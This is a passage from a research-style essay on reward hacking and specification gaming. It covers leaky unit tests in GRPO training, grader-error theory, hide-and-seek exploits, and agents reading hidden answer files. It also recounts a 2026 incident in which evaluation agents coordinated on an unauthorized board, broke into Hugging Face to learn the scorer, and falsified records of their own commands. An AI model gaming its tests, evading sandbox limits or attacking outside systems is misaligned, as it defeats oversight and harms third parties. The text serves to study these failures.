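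Most likely, pretraining supplies the knowledge for exploits like these, while examples and hints mainly raise the chance that a model uses it on the task at hand. That increase can determine whether the exploit appears when the model is small, the problems are very hard or the run is short. The examples can also come from another model rather than a researcher, as in Countdown, where o4-mini's cheating entered other models' training data unnoticed.

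This supports the view that pretraining helps only for exploits that combine familiar programming tricks. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning finding an exploit that would be new to programmers. Even the models that had learned to cheat on many tasks didn't search very hard for new ways to cheat. In Yudelson and Ivanov's maze test, the trained models could have found the file that computed their reward and seen how to game it. They succeeded the few times they looked, but they usually tried their first idea and stopped.

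## Wrong programs the untrained model already wrote

A model that is trying to solve the problem can still pass a weak test with a wrong program, because the program earns full marks if no test triggers its bugs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes these false positives, which come from gaps in the tests, from cases where a model games the tests, for example by fetching the correct solution from the internet. Both count as specification gaming here, but the accidental kind should lie about as close to ordinary behavior as an exploit can, because a small model's ordinary behavior includes many bugs.

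It is less clear whether training leaves such bugs as common as before or reinforces them until the model writes little else.

### Three tests or a hundred

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small language model, on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection under two reward schemes. In one, a program earned its reward by passing the exercise's original tests, of which there are about three. In the other, it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests instead. All other settings were the same, and each scheme had five runs of 400 GRPO steps without a KL penalty. Zhang then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

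A rewarded false positive is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. Before training, Zhang had each model write 16 programs per exercise and calculated the exercise's leakiness, the fraction of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. If eight programs passed the original tests and two of those failed the extra ones, the leakiness was 0.25.

Zhang preregistered the main questions, writing down the measurements and criteria before the data existed. Zhang chose the exploratory analyses after seeing data, so their results deserve less confidence.

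| Result | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and false positives during training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Preregistered |
| Extra false positives on leaky exercises, compared with clean ones | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points | Preregistered |
| Trend in false positives over 400 steps | Flat | Slight decline | Flat | Preregistered |
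| False positives that were genuinely wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% | Exploratory |

Training on the weak tests harmed the model's ability on new problems very little, if at all, which was the main preregistered question. After 400 steps, the main model scored 0.20 percentage points lower when trained on the weak tests than when trained on the strong ones. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest tolerable gap.

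During training, about 59% of the programs in the weak-test runs earned the reward, compared with 50% in the strong-test runs. Almost all of the difference came from false positives.

### The same mistakes before and after

Before training, 15.3% of the main model's passing programs were false positives. The share stayed about the same during training, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last.

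The false positives also stayed concentrated in the same exercises. On the 77 exercises where the untrained model had produced them, they made up 45.9% of rewarded programs during training, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The correlation of 0.80 is useful to anyone choosing training problems, because one round of sampling takes little compute and shows where wrong code will pass the tests. It also suggests that the policy's mistakes changed little during training.

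Training had opportunities to reinforce these wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so only programs that failed the extra tests received positive advantage. In other groups, false positives received no more advantage than correct programs.

To check whether the mistakes came from training, Zhang examined the untrained models on 11 exercises with persistent false positives. On nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. Pooling the samples differently changes the count to seven or ten.

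Faults in the extra tests weaken this exploratory comparison. One exercise asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters, but a bug in the reference solution behind the extra tests made them require 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1. Another exercise is about whole numbers, but some of its extra tests supply decimals. In at least five of the 11 exercises, Zhang's own audit attributed most of the failures to the tests or to time limits. The finding still holds without those five, because the untrained models matched or exceeded the trained ones on five of the remaining six.

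Faulty tests also explain why only about half of the false positives count as wrong code. In one trial audit, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests, and in a second, 6 of 20 programs labeled as wrong turned out not to be. Zhang then classified all 2,821 of the main model's rewarded false positives by written rules. As the rules covered more kinds of test fault, the share of programs classified as wrong fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%, or 1,342 programs. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs come from the same few exercises.

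By the measures used for other exploits, these bugs are very close to the policy's ordinary behavior. False positives made up 8.8% of all programs in the main model's weak-test runs, a rarity of 2.4 nats, compared with 7 for overwriting the tests. They earn the maximum reward and look like honest attempts, which they are.

### How much training was there?

The small size of the runs limits what the flat trend can show. If 2,821 false positives were 8.8% of all programs, the five runs produced about 32,000 programs, or 16 per step. With eight programs per group, each step covered two exercises, so each exercise came up only about three times in a run.

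Training therefore rarely rewarded any single mistake. The exercise with decimals in its tests produced 97 rewarded false positives in 2,000 steps, or about 0.05 per step, compared with 1.92 per step in Lyu and colleagues' main experiments. An individual bug in Zhang's runs had little chance to become dominant, even if training would eventually have favored it.

An exploit can still spread when a model sees each problem only a few times. Wong and colleagues' model also saw each problem only about three times, and it learned to overwrite its tests. But its runs had 16 times as many programs per step, and the same trick worked on every problem.

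Zhang also ran a preregistered continuation, with new 800-step runs for the DeepSeek and Llama models, and false positives again did not grow. The evidence is fairly strong for DeepSeek, since the runs would probably have revealed a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. It is weak for Llama, because a four-point rise over the whole run would have gone unnoticed about 63% of the time. Both models trained on the same 250 exercises as before, and nobody has repeated the experiment with larger models or longer programs.

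A comparison on longer tasks suggests that weak tests can do more harm than Zhang found. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to fix bugs in real software. They used 4,889 tasks whose original tests accepted a plausible wrong fix, with those tests in one run and stronger ones in another. On a separate benchmark, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the problems after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

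Liu and colleagues did not report whether wrong fixes became more common, so this result doesn't show an increase. Their training dropped a task once all eight attempts passed. By step 250 it had dropped 40.9% of tasks under the original tests and 29.0% under the stronger ones, so the model trained on the original tests may have done worse partly because it lost practice on tasks it hadn't really solved. Most of their comparisons also rest on a single run. Still, all their tasks had weak tests, compared with under a third of Zhang's, and a gap of at least 3.6 points is hard to dismiss.

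### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Zhang could only sample programs, so sampling noise might have hidden a slow change. Li and colleagues chose a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer at every step. Their 64 prompts ask for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and the policy, a network with about 100,000 weights, can give any answer from 00 to 99. On each prompt the grader accepts the right answer and one wrong answer, which the researchers had planted in the policy's earlier training.

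They then varied how many prompts shared the wrong answer that the grader accepted, from a different one for each prompt to a single one, say 97, for all 64. The grader's error rate was the same in both cases because it accepted one of the 99 wrong answers on each prompt.

Sharing matters because every prompt uses the same weights. Suppose the grader accepts 97 on a fraction u of the prompts, and a fraction V of all the policy's answers pass. Training compares each reward with the average, so 97 gets an advantage of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. If the policy gives 97 equally often on every prompt, and training on any prompt affects all the others equally, the net push on 97 is proportional to

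u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

At the start of training, about 47.5% of the policy's answers passed (V ≈ 0.475). Training makes an answer more likely if the share of prompts it passes on, u, is above V, and less likely if it is below. At that point, u − V was about −0.46 for an answer that passes on one prompt in 64 and about +0.53 for one that passes on every prompt. An answer that passes on 60% of prompts becomes more likely at first, then less likely once more than 60% of the policy's answers pass.

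The hack fraction is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. It was 0.128 before training. After training, it fell to 0.025 when each prompt had its own wrong answer and rose to 0.160 when all prompts shared the same wrong answer.

The second figure is much less certain than the first. It is an average of ten runs, and one of them ended at 0.56. The median was 0.11, slightly below the starting level, so a typical run at this end showed no amplification at all. Whether the shared answer spread depended heavily on the learning rate:

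| Learning rate | Change in hack fraction, separate wrong answers | Change in hack fraction, one shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

Hacking ended higher with the shared answer than with separate ones at every rate in the table. But both kinds of wrong answer became rarer at the lowest rate and more common at the highest. The formula for the net push doesn't predict this, and Li and colleagues found that influences it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes.

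A control experiment shows that the shared weights caused the difference between the two ends. Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network and trained each copy on that prompt alone. The number of prompts sharing a wrong answer then had almost no effect on how common that answer became, and even the answer that passed on every prompt became rarer.

An error also spreads more easily if the starting policy tends to make it where the grader misses it. With GRPO, hacking grew once a wrong answer passed on more than about 27% of prompts, well below the simple formula's estimate of 47.5%. One reason is that the policy gave wrong answers more often on some prompts than on others. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, the policy gave that answer about 3.3% of the time where it passed and 0.5% of the time elsewhere. When a wrong answer passed on a quarter of the prompts, those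 prompts accounted for 68% of the policy's total probability of giving it.

This may also explain why Zhang's false positives neither spread nor faded. In the multiplication task, 97 is a possible answer to every prompt, so training on the prompts where it is rejected can make it less likely. The model would hardly ever answer an exercise about square numbers with a faulty program for counting capital letters, so other exercises have almost no chance to penalize that program. Li and colleagues place Zhang's result between their two extremes, but nobody has measured how much the exercises' mistakes overlap. Programs can also share a mistake, such as failing to handle empty lists, without sharing any text, which has no counterpart in the multiplication task.

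### When wrong answers gain on right ones

Moya and colleagues give a general condition for the moment at which accepted errors start to gain on correct answers. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, each taken as a group. Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

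The first term is the leakage described earlier, and the second is hack bias, which can't be negative.

The simplest case has one correct answer and one error, each with its own adjustable score. The first term is then −1 and the squared length is 2, so q grows when −1 + 2q > 0, which means the error is already more common than the correct answer. In a network with shared weights, a rare error can become more common from the start if it uses the same skills as correct answers, and a fairly common one can become rarer if it doesn't.

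The condition holds for one moment of idealized training, with exact gradients and a grader that never rejects a correct answer, and it can change as the policy changes. It also concerns the mix of accepted answers rather than overall accuracy, so q can rise while the policy becomes more accurate. In simulations that started with q at 0.1, both reward and accuracy improved. When q started at 0.3, accuracy rose and then fell, and when q started at 0.5, accuracy fell throughout.

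Moya and colleagues saw the worst case in a language model with half a billion weights. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of its answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

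Judged by the reward curve alone, training would have looked like a success. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can tell from the grader's verdicts alone whether accepted answers are wrong, unless they know something more about the task. This is why Zhang needed a second set of tests.

### Selection and amplification

According to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), rewarding a wrong fix can stall or derail a model's learning. It cites *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which found both outcomes in models trained to add decimal numbers. The graders in that study had deliberate faults that applied to every problem. When a grader accepted near misses as well as correct answers, the model gave so many near misses that by about step 50 the grader accepted almost all of its wrong answers. Accuracy then stopped improving, well below the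 level reached with a perfect grader.

Near misses were presumably as ordinary for these models as bugs were for Zhang's. Both experiments rewarded mistakes that came naturally, but only the experiment with sums rewarded the same kind of mistake on every problem. Training mostly selects existing errors when each is rewarded on a single task, but it can amplify them when the same habit is rewarded on many. This also fits deliberate exploits such as overwriting the tests.

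The effect of an error also depends on how it relates to correct work. Egashira and colleagues tried graders that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy leveled off. When the word was "python", the model began to write code and make up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. In further runs with three-word phrases, rare phrases that tended to accompany correct answers still spread, while those that accompanied wrong answers faded. This is what one would expect if leakage determines whether rare errors spread.

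The grader's overall error rate poorly predicts how accurate the trained model will be. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer errors, but the models ended up less accurate, apparently because they learned to guess too high or too low. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors from a grader. Removing the one wrong answer that all prompts shared left the policy 8 points more accurate than removing 64 separate ones. At three times the learning rate, the difference was 38 points.

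## Exploits reached in stages

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were present before training began, so the policy didn't have to reach them in stages. Other exploits look nothing like a policy's initial behavior, but the policy can still reach them in short steps if each new behavior makes the next easier to find by chance or gives the next a value it didn't have before.

OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek is a well-documented example. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. An episode lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders earned 1 point on each step when all of them were out of sight and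 lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for using a box or a ramp.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

The agents went through six strategies. The episode counts below are running totals from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Episodes before it appeared | What made it worth finding |
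|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Few | The reward itself |
| Hiders build forts from locked boxes | 25 million | Seekers had learned to chase hiders in the open |
| Seekers climb into the forts by ramp | 100 million | Forts kept out seekers on the ground |
| Hiders lock the ramps far from the fort | 110 million | Ramps had made forts unsafe |
| Seekers ride boxes to the forts | 380 million | Seekers could no longer bring a ramp to a fort |
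| Hiders lock the boxes before hiding | 458 million | Box riding had made forts unsafe again |

In the fifth strategy, box surfing, a seeker stands on a box, grips it, and carries it along as it moves. This works because the environment lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. Box surfing is a borderline case of specification gaming, because the seekers do find the hiders, but they travel in a way the designers hadn't foreseen. Baker and colleagues list it among the ways their agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment.

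A seeker riding a box across the arena looks very far from an untrained agent moving aimlessly, but it was much closer to what seekers were doing just before. They already dragged objects around and climbed ramps. They still had to drag a box to a locked ramp, step from the ramp onto the box, and keep moving while holding on.

Even so, the step from locked ramps to box surfing took some 270 million episodes, or 71% of all training up to that point. The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, and they would have missed box surfing if they had stopped training at 200 million episodes.

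Some seekers must have surfed by chance during that wait, or training would have had nothing to reinforce. An event that happens once in 270 million episodes has a rarity of 19.4 nats. The run in which Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests produced 51,200 answers, and an event that happens once in that many has a rarity of 10.8 nats. A behavior about 5,000 times as rare could therefore have appeared in the hide-and-seek run. Box surfing may have been much more common than once in 270 million episodes, since much of the wait could have gone into making it reliable.

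### A path that depends on the opponent

The two teams' rewards cancel out, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area. Their combined score therefore can't climb from stage to stage, unlike the boat's score, which probably rose as the boat learned its loop. Each new strategy was better only against what the opponents were doing at the time. Surfing would have helped seekers little in the first stage, when hiders were running around in the open.

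A reward curve doesn't reliably show when a new strategy appears. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues think this happened because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. To follow the stages, they tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. Box surfing caused only a slight increase in box movement during the main part of the game.

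The later stages also depended on how varied the arenas were. All six strategies appeared when the walls and starting positions were random. Without walls, training with teams of one to three agents stopped at four strategies, and training with one agent on each side stopped at two. Baker and colleagues don't test why, but in varied arenas some of the objects will sometimes already be in position for an exploit. If a box happens to lie beside a locked ramp, a seeker that climbs the ramp and keeps walking may land on the box.

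The amount of play collected for each update also mattered. The standard run used 64,000 short stretches. OpenAI reported that with 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached the fourth strategy in the episodes allotted. Without that strategy, seekers could have carried a ramp to the fort and would have had much less reason to surf.

Policies may have reached other exploits in the same way. Packt Hub describes hiders that abused the simulator's contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and Inverse reports that they did this by pushing the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles. Hiders that already moved ramps to the edge of the arena would often have pressed them against those walls at many angles. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. Seekers that regularly brought ramps to walls would have had many chances to discover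 this. None of these accounts says how many episodes passed before either exploit appeared or how many runs found it.

### What happens when a step gets longer

Two variants of the game come closer to measuring how the size of a step affects the search. In one, hiders could also earn points by eating food while out of sight. The food kept reappearing at random places inside a central square, so the best fort was one that enclosed the whole square. Baker and colleagues varied the square's size:

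| Side of the square, as a share of the arena's | Training before hiders enclosed it |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 15 billion samples |
| 1/5 | 45 billion samples |
| 1/4 | Never: they built a small fort and ignored the food |

Making the square's area 44% larger tripled the training the hiders needed to reach the better strategy. With a further increase of about half, they did not reach it and stayed with the small fort, which was good enough. The better strategy is legitimate play, not an exploit, but policies would presumably have the same trouble reaching an exploit one step beyond a strategy that already works well.

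In the other variant, seekers earned 3 points for each pellet of food they collected, hiders lost the same amount, and the hiders had the first half of the game to prepare. The hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, rather than build a large fort around the food as the researchers had expected. This took 35 billion samples with no penalty for standing near a wall, about 70 billion when hiders lost points for it after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when the penalty applied throughout. The penalty slowed the discovery of the exploit but did not prevent it. Under the constant penalty, the hiders learned to stay near the center and use a long box to push the seekers away from them.

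### Stages that researchers plan

The stages in hide-and-seek were unplanned, whereas *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) used a planned curriculum, leading from flattery to reward tampering, to study whether language models would come to interfere with their own reward. An experiment like this can show whether habits a policy learns from milder exploits carry over to more serious ones, but not whether the same stages would arise in a usable order in ordinary training, because the researchers chose them.

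Later models have reached comparable behavior without a planned curriculum. For example, Yudelson and Ivanov's models replaced the programs that ran their tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a training run at OpenAI in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software. The agent exploited a weakness in its testing interface to reach the original, copied that software into its answer and received a high reward.

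### How one hack leads to another within a session

A model can also build on its earlier behavior without any change to its weights, because its earlier actions stay in its context. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tests this with Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, with the answer stored in a file the model could find. Each session had ten games, and all earlier games stayed in the model's context. Three models played 20 sessions each. They often played several games before first reading the file, but then almost always read it again. Two other models never read it in this setting.

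The paper calls hacking "addictive", but its comparison can't show whether one hack leads to another or some sessions are just more prone to hacking. If half of all sessions had a hack in every game and the other half had none, the hack rate would be 50% overall and 100% after an earlier hack, even though no hack caused another. Comparing the same session before and after its first hack is more informative, and the delay of several games before that hack suggests that something changed during the session.

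The simplest explanation is that finding the file was the hard part. Once the model knew where to look, the exploit took one command. On such a path, the first step is the hardest and later ones take almost no effort. In a recorded example, Gemini 3.1 Pro decrypted a hidden file in one game and then checked whether the same approach would work in the next.

A further experiment varied how hard the file was to find. At the easiest level, the prompt gave its location. At the next, the model had to list the contents of its own folder, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. The two models that had never hacked in the ten-game sessions, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file every time when told where it was. In 30 sessions at each of the five harder levels, they never read it, even when finding it only required listing a folder. The other three models hacked less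 often as the file became harder to find.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger exploit developed in stages while OpenAI was evaluating its models' cybersecurity skills. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some found ways around both restrictions, and hundreds then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

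The agents reached this exploit by reasoning and by messaging one another. Unlike box surfing, it did not come from gradient steps, because the evaluation did not update the models' weights.

OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than five days. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

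The build-up began with tasks that had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. As with the small models trained on hard math problems, cheating offered the largest gain on tasks where honest attempts earned nothing.

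On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Within hours they also worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it.

The agents could have submitted the flag at that point and earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. But some had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They began looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, such as swapping in an easier target, altering the records of their own work or interfering with the scorer. Knowing how the scorer worked would help with all of these, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find traces of other evaluation runs.

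Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack. Others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or gain resources for the whole group. On July 11, after one agent demonstrated a working way in, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

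Breaking into another company's servers was extremely different from ordinary behavior on a test question, by the measures used for other exploits. Yet it brought the agents no closer to the maximum score than the flags they already had, and OpenAI says it improved no scores. The agents broke in because they misunderstood how the scorer worked.

### What training contributed

Although the break-in happened during an evaluation, some of the behaviors involved had appeared in training. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI later found that unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. It believes this habit grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together.

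According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), attempts to probe the surrounding systems also increased during such a run when the agents' normal tools were missing or broken, and models sometimes received rewards after using these unintended methods. OpenAI says that training reinforced the probing and that this may have contributed to the model's behavior in July.

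Events in July give some support to the idea that the tendency lay in the model. Early that month, OpenAI rebuilt the system that agents had been using to communicate, which erased their messages. New evaluation runs began on the evening of July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were communicating again. A few hours later, an agent unaware that others were already doing so set up the board that became the main one. The agents evidently didn't need their predecessors' notes to start communicating again. But a capable model stuck on an impossible task might have done the same without any earlier reward for probing, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

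### How the steps added up

The large number of agents made a rare first step likely, and the shared board made it easy to copy. If one agent in 10,000 would have found a way into Hugging Face by itself, about two of 20,000 isolated agents would have done so. With the board, one success was enough to bring in hundreds of agents. An evolutionary search that keeps its best individuals can also build on a rare success. A message explaining what worked can raise an exploit's probability, much as the examples and hints did in the coding experiments.

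Reasoning also let some agents risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. If these had been training attempts scored individually, those failures would have made the behavior rarer, as in the hypothetical score-file example. An agent that plans can accept a loss now for a gain it expects later, or to benefit other agents. OpenAI found that the agents driving the incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and that some tried riskier strategies as they worked longer.

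The sequence of events is fairly well established, but not the probability of each step. METR worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. These instances made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small tests in which agents had falsified the record of their own commands. Selection is a bigger limitation for measuring distance, because nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the board. They don't show how many other agents received an impossible task and gave up, or how many would have attacked Hugging Face without being asked.

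Baker and colleagues also didn't report how often seekers in hide-and-seek surfed by chance before surfing became common. Their environment is public, so researchers could train seekers up to that point, freeze the weights and count how often they surf. For the July incident, researchers could give the same unsolvable tasks to isolated agents, show half of them a message from another agent, and compare how many in each group leave their assigned task. They would probably have to use a different model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the one behind most of the break-in.

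## What the cases show about training and extreme optima

Some of these exploits were already part of the policy's ordinary behavior, while others looked nothing like it. In the table, "not recorded" means nobody published the figure.

| Exploit | Starting probability | Path | Behavioral difference | Closeness to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circling the lagoon | Not recorded | Probably a steady rise | Large from human racing, probably small from untrained steering | Unknown; 20% above human players |
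| Lego arm flipping the brick | Not recorded | Probably one lucky knock | Small | Well below stacking |
| Sims's creatures falling over | Not recorded | Score rises with height | Small for a random pile of blocks | Not recorded |
| Q*bert bug | Not recorded | Ordinary play, then no known partial version | Large | Unknown; about 40 times the previous record |
| Answers that fool a reward model (best-of-n) | Roughly 1 in 60,000 or more | None needed | Not recorded | The best of up to 60,000 samples |
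| "{" and 13 other patterns that fool AI judges | About 1 in 9,200 for all 14 together, before planting | A single step | The whole answer | The best ones pass 85% to 90% of the time |
| Overwriting the tests | 0.09% | Useful tests, then superfluous ones, then empty ones | A few added lines | Full marks |
| Changing the Countdown target | Not recorded | One step from a failed attempt | One number | Full marks if the sum is right |
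| Disabling the Countdown check | Near zero, even after training on examples | A single step | One function | Full marks every time |
| Wrong programs that pass weak tests | 15% of passing programs | None needed | Small | Full marks |
| Box surfing | Not recorded | Four earlier strategies | Large from untrained play, small from the strategy before | Depends on the opponent |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Not recorded | Many stages of reasoning and messages | Very large | No gain over the flags agents already had |

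Most of these exploits lay near something the policy already did. Where researchers measured a starting probability and reinforcement learning then made the exploit common, the run would have sampled it within a few dozen steps. Exploits that earned full marks usually tied with an honest solution. But the training method explains part of this pattern, because gradient training directly reinforces only what it samples, so an exploit too rare to appear would hardly ever have made it into the table. Seven of the twelve rows also have no starting probability, and for those the only evidence of nearness is a plausible path from the policy's ordinary behavior to the exploit.

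The clearest exceptions are the Q*bert bug, box surfing and the break-in, which all involved more search than a typical training run. The Q*bert run tested hundreds of noisy networks per update, box surfing emerged over hundreds of millions of episodes, and the break-in involved agents that could plan and share what they found. The design search that piled carbon atoms onto a single point is a similar case, though it had no starting policy. This pattern is broadly consistent with edge instantiation. However, the break-in was the farthest from ordinary behavior and brought no extra reward, so distant exploits do not necessarily score highly.

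### Searching every plan

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, accepts much of the worry about extreme maxima but doubts that it applies to trained agents. In 2022, he and Garrett Baker considered an agent that predicts the results of every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score. They argued that such an agent will choose a plan that exploits flaws in the scoring rule, almost regardless of what the rule is supposed to measure.

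Their reason is the optimizer's curse. Every estimate of a plan's value contains some error, and the plan with the highest estimate tends to have a large error in its favor. If all plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high on average by about 0.85σ among three plans, 3.2σ among a thousand, and 4.9σ among a million.

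That growth is slow, and a designer could probably tolerate it. Turner's argument depends on worse errors. If a person's judgment determines the score, a large enough set of plans will include one that presents an argument so persuasive or confusing that the person gives the plan an absurdly high score. An agent with 10 possible actions at each of 50 moments has 10⁵⁰ plans to choose from, and the designer has to get the score right for even the most deceptive of them.

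Turner and Baker illustrate the alternative with two children. One cares only about how his mother would rate his behavior. As he gets smarter, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and gives higher ratings when he spends time near that teacher. Eventually he discovers strange scribbles that would raise her rating from 8 to 10,000,000. The other cares about working hard. He may make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for the scribbles.

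A trained agent might resemble the second child. Turner says that he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions, and that these mostly come from habits of thought. An agent that knows its judgment can be fooled also has a reason to avoid thoughts that would fool it, whereas an agent that searches everything has to evaluate them.

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI risk, objected that an AI that searches less thoroughly would lose a fair competition with one that searches more. Turner replied that exhaustive search wastes effort, because the agent has to guard against its own search finding plans that exploit its scoring rule. Dai also pointed out that people consider few plans and still fall for scams and crazy ideologies, sometimes ones they invented themselves. Turner partly conceded this second objection, which I think is harder to answer because a restricted search can still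 find bad plans.

### Why training might miss the maximum

In a separate 2022 essay, Turner questioned whether training produces agents that pursue reward. He limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of their environment, where reward determines which computations training strengthens. This doesn't require the agent to want reward, much as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care about it.

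Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms reach the best possible policy, but they assume conditions such as trying every action in every situation. Turner notes that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. A person, for example, can go through life without trying the most rewarding drug, so its reward never shapes their habits.

In his maze example, an agent has learned to collect raspberries for 1 point each, and a blueberry worth 100 points lies at the end of a maze that the agent enters with probability p. If a single adjustable number controls the choice, the exact gradient toward entering the maze is 99p(1 − p). This is about 25 when p is one half and about 0.0001 when p is one in a million. In 100,000 attempts at the lower probability, the agent has a 90% chance of never entering the maze, in which case the 100 points have no effect on its training.

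GRPO further reduces the influence of an extreme score. If one answer in a group of 16 outscores the other 15, which all score the same, its advantage is 3.9 whether it leads by 1 point or by 100. Training therefore gives the policy no special push toward the highest score an objective allows.

Other work on optimization supports these doubts. *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (2024) notes that policy gradient methods need a concave or pseudo-concave objective to find the global maximum, which is roughly one with no lower peaks or plateaus where training can get stuck. The Lego arm's reward had at least one such place, where the arm kept holding the brick. A forum post, *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, states that local learning does not find global optima. It argues that separate runs end with similar losses because many random differences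 average out, not because every run finds the best weights.

A commenter on Turner's essay was less convinced, arguing that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favor the reward-seeking policy over time. Another commenter argued that if the agent in the maze could foresee how the blueberry would change it, it could also foresee the 100 points and would go and get them.

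Turner has since moved partway toward the critics. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. He still predicts that this pursuit won't arise spontaneously, and cites the curriculum experiment that led from flattery to reward tampering, where the model very rarely rewrote its own reward function. But at 256 answers per step, even a behavior that occurs once in 4,000 answers would appear about every 16 steps, and training could reinforce it if it increased the reward.

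### Whose exploit is it?

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied to a later post in which Turner developed the contrast between valuing a thing and valuing a grader's opinion of it. Suppose Byrnes wants diamonds and builds an AI that values diamonds directly, with no grader to fool. The AI's concept of a diamond may still differ from his. If it then fills a warehouse with something that only the AI counts as diamonds, Byrnes will see an edge-case exploit, even though it is a clever way to make a lot of diamonds by the AI's own concept. Removing the grader removes the conflict within the AI, but the AI and its designer can still disagree about what counts as a diamond.

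Byrnes also thought Turner was really objecting to a simple grader that nobody updates and that has to evaluate an enormous range of plans. After they talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement largely to unclear writing and clarified that he meant agents that mainly or only optimize the grader's output.

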